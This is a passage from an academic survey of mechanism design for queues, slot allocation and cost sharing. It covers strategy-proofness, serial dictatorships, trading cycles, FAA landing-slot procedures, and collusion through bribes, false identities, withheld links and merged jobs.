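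De (2019) reports in *Incentive and normative analysis on sequencing problem* that Kayı and Ramaekers proved that no efficient mechanism for sequencing problems is coalitionally strategy-proof. De compares this with Mitra and Mutuswami's result on the strong version of this property for queues.

Weak group strategy-proofness is still possible. Suppose each agent pays the length of its job times the total waiting cost of everyone behind it, with no refunds. For each pair of agents, one waits for the other's job and the other pays for the delay, and an agent that reports honestly always gets the cheaper of these two roles. If a coalition misreports, the member who ends up furthest back waits for all its partners, so their false reports do not reduce its payment. That member does at least as well when everyone is honest.

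Balancing the budget gives agents a new way to collude. Banerjee and colleagues describe a balanced VCG mechanism for three or more agents that divides each pair's payment equally among the agents outside the pair, as the mechanism of Suijs and Mitra does for equal jobs. In the example, the transfers are −13, 1 and 12. If agents 2 and 3 report 5 and 1.5 instead of 4 and 1, the order stays the same, and their transfers rise to 1.5 and 15.

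Agent 2 pays twice agent 3's report and gets back three times that report, because agent 1's job is longer than agent 2's. Agent 2 therefore gains when agent 3 reports more. If all three jobs were the same length, agent 2's transfer would be zero whatever agent 3 reported.

Fairness and protection against manipulation by pairs conflict here too. De proves that with more than two agents, no efficient and egalitarian-equivalent mechanism is pairwise strategy-proof. He assumes that the reference position is the last one, since it is the only position where the finishing time is the same for every agent. The first two agents can then both gain by reporting slightly more. De also shows that such a mechanism cannot always avoid a deficit, whereas with equal jobs the designer could avoid one by choosing the first position as the reference.

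### Welfare guarantees for unequal jobs

Banerjee and colleagues consider only individual misreports. They guarantee each agent the welfare it would have if its job finished at a certain time and it received no transfer. An efficient and strategy-proof mechanism can offer this guarantee if and only if the promised time is at least as long as the agent's own job takes. If the promised time were shorter, an agent with a higher waiting cost would need more compensation, but its refund cannot depend on its own report.

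An agent's smallest refund is the one needed at the waiting cost where its guarantee is hardest to meet. Mechanisms that use these refunds are called relative pivotal mechanisms. Suppose each agent in the example is guaranteed its average finishing time in a random order, which is 4.5, 4 and 3.5 periods for agents 1, 2 and 3. Agent 1's guarantee is hardest to meet at a waiting cost of 6, where it ties with agent 2 for first place. The smallest transfers that meet all the guarantees are −9, 6 and 5.5, so the mechanism runs a deficit of 2.5.

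Banerjee and colleagues find that, with three agents, a mechanism can offer this guarantee without ever running a deficit only when the jobs are equal. If the agents have already arrived in some order and the mechanism guarantees each agent at least what it would get in that order, the mechanism must run a deficit for some waiting costs. If it guarantees each agent only the welfare of being last, it can always balance the budget when there are three or more agents.

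### Arrivals, changing costs and the option to leave

All these models assume that every agent is present before service begins. If agents arrive over time, a later arrival may wait longer because of an agent who has already left, which makes it harder to settle payments immediately. Han, Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami study this setting in *The on-line transfer rule for queueing with arrivals* (2024).

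Waiting costs can also change from one period to the next. Bandhu, De and Dube (2025), in *Queueing Problem with Dynamic and Heterogeneous Opportunity Costs*, look for a queue that keeps the largest individual waiting cost as low as possible, following the philosopher John Rawls. In their example, each agent's cost depends on its position as follows:

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
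| i | 2 | 13 | 14 |
| j | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| k | 5 | 14 | 15 |

The order i, j, k has the lowest total cost, 24, but agent k bears 15 of it. The order k, i, j costs 26 in total, and no agent bears more than 13.

Bandhu and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof mechanism always selects a queue of this kind if agents can have any such costs. Such a mechanism exists if each agent's later costs follow a publicly known function of its first-period cost, so that only the first-period cost is private. Both results concern individual misreports.

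Coalitions might have more ways to manipulate such a queue, because one agent's report can change the order of two others. Bandhu and colleagues give another example, in which their algorithm serves agent b before agent c when agent a is present, but c before b when a is absent. In an ordinary efficient queue, the order of two agents depends only on their own waiting costs, apart from ties.

In an April 2026 paper for the Universidad del Rosario, Kayi and Ramaekers prove an impossibility result for queues that can leave agents out. The result holds even if the mechanism can pay or charge the agents who are left out. In the proof, three agents' reports stay fixed while the fourth agent changes its report. Efficiency, a balanced budget and equal treatment together force part of the fourth agent's transfer to change from 0.25 to 1.75, but strategy-proofness requires that part not to depend on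 the agent's own report.

Kayi and Ramaekers show that when efficiency requires serving everyone, every agent under the balanced mechanism would rather stay than leave with nothing. They do not consider coalitions. With four or more agents, the second and third in the queue can manipulate this mechanism together.

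## Queues without money

Some queues, such as those for public clinic appointments or public housing, cannot use payments. The mechanism can then only use people's reports to put them in order, and what it can achieve depends on whether everyone wants the same places.

### When everyone wants to go first

Suppose every agent has a positive waiting cost, so everyone prefers an earlier place, and the mechanism leaves nothing to chance. If it is strongly group strategy-proof, it must ignore the reports altogether:

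1. An agent's report cannot affect their own place. If one report led to an earlier place than another, the agent would always send that report, whatever their true waiting cost.
2. An agent's report cannot affect anyone else's place either. The others always share the same remaining places, so if any of them moved, at least one would move up. That agent would gain from the report, and the agent who sent it would lose nothing.

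Changing one agent's report never changes the order, and one can turn any set of reports into any other by changing one report at a time, so the order is the same whatever the agents report. Payments avoid this because they can make an earlier place too expensive for an agent who does not mind waiting.

Weak group strategy-proofness is slightly less restrictive. For example, a mechanism can always put agent 3 last and use agent 3's report to decide which of the other two goes first. Agents 1 and 2 cannot affect the order, and agent 3 can never gain, so no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting.

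With four agents, two can trade such favours. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share the first two places, and agent 1 goes first only if agent 3 reports a waiting cost above 5. Agents 3 and 4 share the last two places, and agent 3 goes ahead of agent 4 only if agent 1 reports more than 5. No agent's report affects their own place, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. But if agents 1 and 3 have waiting costs of 4 and 3, they can each move up one place by both reporting 6.

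A fixed order can be very inefficient. In the earlier example with waiting costs of 9, 5 and 2, its total waiting cost could be 23, when the minimum is 9. If the waiting costs are 9, 0.1 and 0.1, serving the agent with the highest waiting cost last gives a total of 18.1, when the minimum is 0.3.

Drawing lots treats everyone equally. With costs of 9, 5 and 2, each agent waits one period on average, for an average total cost of 16. If agents care only about their average wait, letting their reports influence the odds would not help. The average waits always add up to the same total, so the argument above applies to them too, and a strongly group strategy-proof lottery must fix each agent's average wait in advance.

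### Choosing in turn

Reported preferences are more useful when tastes differ. Some patients prefer morning appointments and others prefer afternoon ones, so a clinic can ask each patient to rank the available slots.

In a serial dictatorship, the agents choose in a fixed order. The first gets their favourite slot, the second gets their favourite of those left, and so on. If everyone prefers earlier slots, the agents are served in the order they choose.

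A serial dictatorship is strongly group strategy-proof if preferences are strict, meaning that nobody is indifferent between two slots. Suppose a coalition misreports and some agents' slots change. The first agent in the order whose slot changes has the same slots to choose from as before, because everyone ahead still has the same slot. An honest agent would make the same choice again, so this agent must belong to the coalition. Honest reporting gave them their favourite available slot, so they are now worse off.

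By the same reasoning, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other allocation makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. This is weaker than maximising total welfare. When everyone wants to go first, every order is Pareto-efficient, however high its total waiting cost.

Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that a mechanism is strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. Neutral means that renaming the slots does not affect who gets which one. Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, credit Szilvia Pápai with showing that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together are equivalent to strong group strategy-proofness when preferences are strict. In the queue, any change of slot makes an agent better or worse off, so a bossy agent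 can help someone in some situation. The equivalence fails in the network, where agents can be indifferent.

A proof of Svensson's result for equal numbers of agents and slots can start with the case where all agents rank the slots the same way. One agent gets the top slot, another gets the second, and so on, which puts the agents in an order. By neutrality, this order is the same whatever ranking they share.

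For any set of true rankings, let sₖ be the slot that the kth agent in this order would get if the agents chose in turn. If everyone reported the ranking s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the kth agent would get sₖ. Now suppose the agents switch to their true rankings one at a time. The only slots that the kth agent truly prefers to sₖ are ones that earlier agents choose, and the shared ranking also places those above sₖ. Strategy-proofness therefore implies that the kth agent still gets sₖ after switching, since otherwise the agent would gain by misreporting when one of the two rankings was true. By non-bossiness, nobody else's slot changes either. Once everyone has switched, the outcome is the one they would reach by choosing in turn.

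### Owners and brokers

A mechanism that is not neutral can give agents rights over particular slots. In David Gale's top trading cycles, each agent starts with one slot and points to the holder of the slot they like best. Following these links always leads to a cycle. Each agent in the cycle takes the slot of the agent they point to and leaves, and the remaining agents repeat the process.

Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange*, generalised this method. An agent may start with several slots. When that agent leaves with one, the rest pass to the remaining agents under preset rules. In a serial dictatorship, for example, the first agent owns every slot, and the next inherits whatever is left. Pápai proved that these exchanges are exactly the mechanisms that are strongly group strategy-proof, Pareto-efficient and reallocation-proof. The last condition rules out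 certain cases in which two agents misreport and then swap the slots they receive.

Pycia and Ünver found all the mechanisms that meet the first two conditions, which they call trading cycles. These mechanisms add a new role, the broker, who can trade a slot away but cannot keep it while other agents remain. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 control slots 1, 2 and 3, but agent 1 is only a broker. If all three prefer slot 1, then slot 2, then slot 3, agent 1 has to trade with agent 2 for slot 2. If agent 1 preferred slot 3 to slot 2, agent 1 would trade with agent 3 instead. The broker's ranking of slots 2 and 3 therefore determines who gets slot 1, whereas an owner who ranked slot 1 first would keep it.

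With brokers, two agents can profit by lying about their preferences and swapping slots afterwards. Suppose agent 3 likes slot 3 best, while the other two still prefer slot 1, then slot 2. If everyone reports honestly, agents 1 and 2 trade, and agent 3 keeps slot 3. But if agent 1 claims to like slot 3 best and agent 3 claims to like slot 1 best, the mechanism has them trade with each other. They can then swap back, which leaves agent 1 with slot 1 and agent 3 with slot 3. Neither lie would have changed anything on its own. Such swaps are not always possible. Pycia and Ünver point out that students may need their school's approval to exchange dormitory rooms.

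Under any strongly group strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient mechanism, every slot has either an owner or a broker at each stage. At the start, a slot's owner gets it whenever they rank it first, and a slot's broker gets their second choice whenever everyone ranks that slot first. Further conditions on how control passes between agents ensure that nobody loses access to a slot by waiting for a later round. When there are more slots than agents, at most one slot has a broker at any stage.

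### What indifference breaks

Suppose a clinic has appointments at 9:00, noon and 16:00, and patient 1, who chooses first, is equally happy with 9:00 and noon. Patient 2 prefers 9:00, then 16:00, and patient 3 prefers noon, then 16:00. The clinic has two ways to break the tie:

| Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|
| noon | 9:00 | 16:00 |
| 9:00 | 16:00 | noon |

Whichever row the clinic selects, patient 1 can claim to want only the other time. This helps either patient 2 or patient 3 without making patient 1 worse off. According to Pycia and Ünver, Lars Ehlers proved in 2002 that no mechanism is both strongly group strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient when agents can be indifferent between objects.

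A mechanism can still protect against manipulation by individuals. In *Queue allocation of indivisible goods*, Svensson (1994) has each person in a queue for houses name all their favourites instead of just one. The planner then offers the next person every house that person could take with everyone ahead still getting one of the favourites they named.

In his example with five people and five houses, the first person is equally happy with houses 1 to 4. The next two both want house 2 or 3, so those houses are no longer available to the last two people. The fourth person is willing to take house 1 or house 5, and the fifth wants house 1. The planner can therefore give house 1 to the fifth person, house 5 to the fourth and house 4 to the first. If the first person had taken house 1 at the start, the fifth would have got house 4, one of their third choices, and nobody would have been better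 off.

Svensson proves that nobody can gain by misreporting on their own, that the outcome is Pareto-efficient, and that nobody prefers the house of someone behind them in the queue. Coalitions can still manipulate this method, as the clinic example shows.

### Landing slots in bad weather

When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at a US airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first spreads the flights out in their scheduled order. Airlines then cancel or further delay some of them, and another procedure moves other flights forward to fill the gaps. This second procedure relies on airlines to report cancellations and the earliest slot that each remaining flight could use.

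Each airline has several flights, so results about agents who receive one object do not apply directly. In *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (2001), Pápai shows that when agents can receive several objects, sequential dictatorships are the only strategy-proof and non-bossy mechanisms that also satisfy citizen sovereignty, which requires every allocation to be possible. In a sequential dictatorship, each agent takes their favourite set of the remaining objects, and earlier choices can affect who goes next. In *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (2024), Babaioff and Manaker Morag study mechanisms that limit each agent to a fixed number of picks. The proof for choosing in turn also covers these mechanisms, provided no agent is indifferent between two sets of objects.

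The FAA reassigns slots with a procedure called Compression. It takes the earliest empty slot and looks for a later flight that could use it, starting with flights of the airline that owns the slot. If the flight belongs to another airline, the owner receives the slot that flight vacates. The alternative of letting one airline choose all its slots first would be disruptive, because the others could not rely on keeping theirs.

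Schummer and Vohra (2013), in *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, assume that an airline gains only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. They prove that, by this standard, no airline can gain under Compression by misreporting when its flights could arrive. An airline that falsely turns down a slot gets a later one, and an airline that falsely accepts a slot gets one it cannot use.

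However, Compression sometimes leaves a group of airlines worse off than if they had traded their original slots among themselves. Schummer and Vohra's alternative, TradeCycle, avoids this by treating each flight as an agent in one of Pápai's exchanges. An airline or a group of airlines is then a coalition of flights, so strong group strategy-proofness prevents it from gaining by misreporting arrival times.

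Neither procedure ensures that airlines report cancellations promptly. In one of Schummer and Vohra's examples, cancellations have left the first three slots empty:

| Slot | Owner | Flight | Earliest slot the flight could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | – |
| 2 | B | – | – |
| 3 | A | – | – |
| 4 | C | C1 | 2 |
| 5 | B | B1 | 4 |
| 6 | A | A1 | 4 |
| 7 | B | B2 | 1 |

If airline A reports both its cancellations, Compression moves B2 to slot 1 and gives A slot 7, which is useless to it. C1 then moves to slot 2, B1 to slot 4 and A1 to slot 5. If A instead hides the cancellation that emptied slot 1, B2 moves to slot 2. C1 then takes slot 3 and A receives slot 4 in exchange, so A1 lands one slot earlier than if A had reported both. A similar manipulation works under TradeCycle.

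### Weighing one flight against another

An airline might accept a delay to one flight to speed up another. Schummer and Abizada (2017), in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*, therefore give each flight a cost per slot of delay. They consider mechanisms that are Pareto-efficient and leave no airline worse off than under the initial schedule. An airline can manipulate every such mechanism in each of three ways: by deliberately delaying a flight, by misreporting a delay cost, and by hiding an empty slot.

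Their example for delay costs resembles bargaining. Airline A has flights in slots 2, 3 and 4, with delay costs of 4, 4 and 3. Airline B has flights in slots 1 and 5, with delay costs of 1 and 3. The mechanism has only two options. In both, A's last flight swaps with B's last flight, which costs A 3 and gains B 3. In return, B's first flight moves back to slot 2 or slot 3, so that one or both of A's other flights can move up:

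| B's first flight moves to | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| slot 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| slot 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

If the mechanism chooses slot 3 when both airlines are honest, B can claim that its first flight has a delay cost of 2. Moving that flight back two slots would then appear to add more delay cost than B gains from the swap, so the mechanism has to choose slot 2. If it chooses slot 2 when both are honest, A can claim that its first flight has a delay cost of only 1.5. Moving that flight up would then not appear to make up for A's loss of 3, so the mechanism has to choose slot 3.

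Schummer and Abizada propose a family of mechanisms that give up Pareto efficiency. Each airline first keeps those of its own slots that it would use. Each rejected slot goes to the next airline on that slot's priority list, which may then release another slot it no longer needs. Once no airline wants further exchanges, each arranges its flights as it likes within its own slots. Delay costs do not affect which slots an airline gets, so it has no reason to misreport those costs.

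Under these mechanisms, if an airline delays reporting a cancellation, no airline's flights land earlier. Airlines therefore cannot gain by delaying these reports even if they can pay one another, a stronger guarantee than strong group strategy-proofness provides. An airline can still sometimes gain by misreporting a flight's arrival time, but only if at least one of its flights lands later as a result. Schummer and Abizada do not extend this result to coalitions.

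### Waiting lists with checks

On a waiting list for public housing, people and homes both arrive over time. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, everyone on the list wants the good equally, but the provider would rather serve some people than others, such as those in greater need. Without checks, people would claim whatever level of need gave them the best chance. The provider can verify a claim at a cost and refuse to serve anyone who lied.

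The paper assumes that the provider never holds back a good while people are waiting. Under this assumption, the best mechanism admits a newcomer only if their reported need exceeds a threshold that depends on who is already waiting. When the list is full, a newcomer who reports a high enough need can replace the person with the lowest reported need. Each available good goes to the person with the highest reported need. The provider checks that person's claim only then, because someone checked earlier might lose their place before being served.

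The thresholds rise when checks become more expensive and fall when goods arrive more often. The mechanism gives each person a reason to report truthfully if everyone else does, but a group might still gain by misreporting together.

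## Manipulations that these guarantees do not cover

Group strategy-proofness covers only false reports by coalitions whose members each take part once, under one name, and do not pay one another. In practice, agents may also be able to pay a neighbour, register twice, disconnect a cable or combine two jobs into one.

### Bribes

In the balanced queue for three agents with waiting costs of 9, 5 and 2, the first agent pays the third agent the waiting cost that the second reports. If the second agent reports 3 instead of 5, the order stays the same and the first agent saves 2. The first agent could pay the second agent 1 to do this. Both would then gain 1, and the third agent would lose 2.

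The third agent could offer the second agent a larger bribe than the first agent could. If the second agent reported just above 2, the first agent would save almost 3, but a report just below 9 would bring the third agent almost 4 more. The second agent's position and transfer stay the same either way, so they can take the larger bribe. The mechanism is still weakly group strategy-proof, because the definition of that property does not cover bribes.

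Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a mechanism bribe-proof if it is strategy-proof and no agent can profitably pay one other agent to misreport. He proves that under a bribe-proof mechanism, no agent's utility can depend on what the others report if there are finitely many outcomes and each agent's preferences can change gradually from any possible type to any other.

To see why, suppose agent i's preferences change very slightly. With finitely many outcomes, whatever i gets after the change must already have been among the best options available to i, so i could have reported the new preferences before the change without losing anything. If this had made agent j better off, j would have paid i to do so. So no small change in i's report can raise j's utility, from any starting point. Schummer also shows that j's utility does not jump as i's report changes, so i's report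 cannot affect it.

The queue meets both conditions. An agent's position determines how much they lose for each unit of waiting cost, so if their utility cannot depend on the others' reports, their position cannot either. It cannot depend on their own report, because changing their position would also move someone else. A bribe-proof queue therefore has a fixed order and fixed transfers, so it can be as inefficient as a fixed queue without money.

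Bribe-proof mechanisms can do more when the harm that agents cause one another is public knowledge. In one of Schummer's examples, an office worker's noisy air conditioner always costs a neighbour 1, and the worker pays the neighbour 1 for using it. The neighbour is therefore equally well off whether or not the worker uses it, and has no reason to offer a bribe.

A continuous range of outcomes can also help prevent bribery. Suppose the neighbours choosing street lamps could pick any amount of lighting, and each person's loss equalled the distance from their ideal. Moving the median would hurt the median voter at least as much as it helped anyone else, so nobody would gain by bribing that voter. If they had to choose a whole number of lamps, a median voter with an ideal of 4.6 would lose only 0.2 by accepting 4 instead of 5. A neighbour who wanted 2 would gain 1 from the change and could easily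 compensate the median voter.

Schummer assumes that the two agents trust each other, which he describes as the worst case for the designer. His results hold even if part of every bribe is lost in the transfer. For richer sets of preferences, he proves that a bribe-proof mechanism must ignore the reports, and Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reaches the same conclusion from weaker conditions. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* finds that simple bribes can work in a second-price auction even when agents do not know each other's values.

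### What fixed prices give up

Schoppmann points out that in cost sharing, only fixed prices are bribe-proof. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, prove a similar result that also covers randomised mechanisms. They require that no coalition of a given size can raise its members' combined utility by misreporting. Only prices posted in advance meet this requirement, even for coalitions of two, and they also resist coalitions of every size.

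In the village with equal shares and values of 5, 4.5 and 2.99, home 3 would lose only 0.01 by bidding 3, but its neighbours would save 1 each, so they could afford to pay it to do so. More generally, an agent whose value is close enough to its price can always change its decision while losing almost nothing. If that decision affected another agent's utility, the other agent could afford to pay for the change. Goldberg and Hartline see it as a weakness of strong group strategy-proofness that even such a tiny loss counts as enough to deter a coalition.

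Fixed prices recover costs poorly. If the homes must never pay more than the total cost, the three prices can add up to at most 9, so at least one is 3 or less. The home with that price may be the only one to connect, at a cost of 7, so the village can be sure of recovering at most 3/7 of the cost. To be sure of covering the full cost, it would have to charge each home at least 7, and three homes would then pay at least 21 for a network that costs 9.

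A seller who wants to maximise profit has a similar problem. Suppose a digital good costs nothing to copy, and all buyers value it at the same amount, between 1 and h. If the probability that this value is at least v is 1/v, every fixed price in that range earns an average of 1 per buyer. A seller who knew the value would earn an average of 1 + ln h per buyer, or about 5.6 if h = 100.

Goldberg and Hartline do better by accepting a small probability that a coalition can gain. Their mechanisms use the bids to estimate a summary of demand, with random rounding that usually prevents a small coalition from changing the estimate. They then set a price from this estimate. For auctions of many identical items, this gives approximately the best profit or welfare. The method works only if a few bids have little effect on the summary, so it would be of little use in a village of three homes.

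Narrowing the definition of collusion does not necessarily widen the choice of mechanisms that resist it. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, study blockchain transaction fees and consider only collusion that is itself incentive-compatible and leaves no participant worse off. With a single bidder, the incentive-compatible mechanisms that resist such collusion are still exactly those with a posted price that is not too high.

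### False identities

An agent who can register under several names can act as a coalition on their own. Computer scientists call the extra identities Sybils. Mazorra (2024), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, studies this manipulation in groups with anonymous members, such as blockchain users.

Suppose a good costs 1 however many people use it, and three people value it at 1.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Under equal sharing, the price starts at 1/3, so the second and third people drop out. The first person then pays 1 and gains 0.1. If the first person also bids 0.3 under a second name, the cost is split four ways, and everyone accepts the price of 0.25. The first person pays twice, for a total of 0.5, and gains 0.6.

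Strong group strategy-proofness does not prevent this because the false identity acts like a paid accomplice. A real fourth person with no use for the good would lose 0.25 by joining, and the first person would have to compensate them. The VCG mechanism is also vulnerable to false names. If two people value the good at 1/3 each, the mechanism does not provide it. If one of them adds two false names that each bid 1, no single bid affects the decision, so everyone gets the good for free.

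One way to deter false identities is to charge everyone 1/2 when at least two people accept, and 1 when only one does. If only one real person accepts, they pay 1 in total with or without a second name. Mazorra shows that this mechanism is also strongly group strategy-proof, but it collects more than the good costs when more than two people use it. It can also be very inefficient. If one person values the good at just below 1 and the others at just below 1/2, nobody gets it, and the social cost is almost (n + 1)/2 times the minimum.

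Mazorra proves that no deterministic mechanism can guarantee a better ratio if it is truthful, deters false identities, treats agents the same whatever their names, and always covers the cost. The proof assumes that participation is voluntary and that agents who bid exactly their price are served. With 100 people the ratio is 50.5, compared with 5.2 for equal sharing without false identities. The limit is this high because an agent could save money by registering twice if their price were more than twice what an extra participant would pay.

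The alternative is to keep equal sharing and accept that people may use false names. False names can lower the social cost, as in the example, where it falls from 1.6 to 1 because the second and third people now get the good too.

Mazorra calls a mechanism Sybil welfare invariant if false identities never raise the social cost above its level under honest bidding. The definition assumes that agents avoid any strategy if another does at least as well in every case and better in some, but they may still misjudge what others will do. If the other two people valued the good at 0.4 each, all three would accept a price of 1/3, and a second name would only raise the first person's payment from 1/3 to 0.5.

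The Shapley mechanism has this property whenever costs are submodular and depend only on the number of people served. Agents have no reason to bid less than their true value under their first name, so everyone who would have been served if all had bid honestly is still served. Extra names can only lower the price and bring in more people. Each newcomer values the service at no less than the price, and the newcomers' combined value is at least the cost they add. The social cost is therefore still at most the harmonic number Hₙ times the minimum, as it is without false identities. However, the mechanism is no longer truthful when agents can use false identities, and Mazorra's result assumes that each person acts alone.

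### Withheld links

In many networks, a home's connection runs through its neighbours' property. *Cost Sharing under Private Valuation and Connection Control* (2023) models this by letting each node report its value and the links it is willing to offer. The network can use a link only if the nodes at both ends offer it.

Suppose the possible links cost 1 from the source to a, 3 from a to b, 2 from b to c, and 4 from the source to c. The cheapest network uses the first three and costs 6. Under Bird's rule, each node pays for the first link on its path to the source, so b pays 3. If b refuses to offer its link to a, c has to connect directly to the source, and b connects through c. b then pays 2 instead of 3, while c pays 4 instead of 2 and the total cost rises to 7.

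Bird's rule has this fault, but other rules avoid it. *Cost Sharing for Connectivity with Budget* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley shares do so when everyone must be connected and values play no role. In each order of arrival, a node pays the amount it adds to the cost. If the earlier nodes' cheapest network already passes through it, it pays nothing and cannot do better. Otherwise its links do not affect their cost, and withholding them can raise the cost of its own connection but never lower it.

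The 2023 paper proves that when values are private, no mechanism can be truthful, efficient and budget-balanced without charging some node more than it bid. The proof only requires nodes to misreport their values, so the same conflict arises in networks where nodes cannot withhold links.

The paper proposes one mechanism that gives up budget balance and another that gives up efficiency. The efficient one charges each connected node the lowest bid that would have kept it connected, as a VCG mechanism does. The balanced one repeatedly picks the group with the lowest average cost among those whose members can all afford it, and divides the cost equally within the group. If a, b and c all value a connection at 10, the rules give these results:

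| Rule | b pays if it offers all its links | b pays if it withholds its link to a | Total collected when all links are offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's rule | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley shares | 2.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Efficient mechanism | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Balanced mechanism | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |

The paper's payment formula for the efficient mechanism needs a correction. It compares the outcome only with smaller groups of the selected nodes, although a node left out might have replaced the one being charged. In the example with three junction boxes, suppose the homes value a connection at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8. The efficient choice leaves out home 3. If home 3 bid 2, it would be connected with one of the others, and the formula would charge it only 1.1. The standard VCG payment, calculated using every group without home 3, is 1.9, which removes the incentive to lie.

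The paper defines truthfulness only for single nodes. Coalitions can manipulate the efficient mechanism by overbidding, as they can with any VCG mechanism for a network. The balanced mechanism closely resembles the egalitarian mechanisms, which are weakly group strategy-proof when agents can misreport only their values. This protection probably also holds when agents can withhold links, since withholding a link never lowers the cost of connecting any group, but the paper does not prove it.

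### Merging and splitting

Agents may also split or merge identities or jobs. Suppose a server runs the shortest job first, and two users have jobs of 4 hours and 3 hours. The longer job finishes after 7 hours. If its owner splits it into two jobs of 2 hours, both finish within 4 hours, and the other user's job finishes after 7.

In 2007, Hervé Moulin studied whether payments could prevent users from gaining by merging jobs, splitting them, or transferring work between them when the server can see each job's length but not its owner. He proved that no payments can prevent both merging and splitting. Payments can stop two users from gaining by transferring work between their jobs, but they cannot stop all such transfers among three or more users.

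A lottery can prevent both merging and splitting if users care only about their average wait. In a 2008 paper, Moulin proposed choosing the last job at random, with probabilities proportional to length, and then repeating this for the remaining jobs. The owner of the 4-hour job finishes last with probability 4/7, whether or not they split it. The lottery is less efficient than always running the shortest job first. In this example, the two users' total wait averages about 3.4 hours instead of 3.

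In networks, merging can create a monopoly. *Merge-proofness and cost solidarity in shortest path games* (Bahel, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2024) studies agents who ship goods from a common source, where the cost of each link is proportional to the amount shipped. Suppose a home needs one unit, which costs 10 to ship directly or 5 through either of two neighbours at the same location. In the core, neither neighbour can be paid, because the home could use the other one for 5. If the two merged, the home would have only one cheap route, and a rule that split the saving of 5 equally would pay the merged neighbour 2.5.

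To prevent this, the rule must pay a single intermediary nothing as well. Bahel and colleagues prove that only one rule is always in the core and never rewards merging. Under this rule, each agent pays the cost of its own shortest path for every unit it receives, and agents who only pass goods along get nothing.

The same rule is the only one in the core under which no agent's share falls when a link becomes more expensive. Agents therefore cannot lower their shares by sabotaging links or exaggerating link costs, but intermediaries also have no financial reason to keep a route open.

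For spanning trees, where a link costs the same however many homes use it, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2015) report in *A monotonic and merge-proof rule in minimum cost spanning tree situations* that no rule prevents profitable merging in the traditional model. Some rules do prevent it if the planner can identify which agents have merged.
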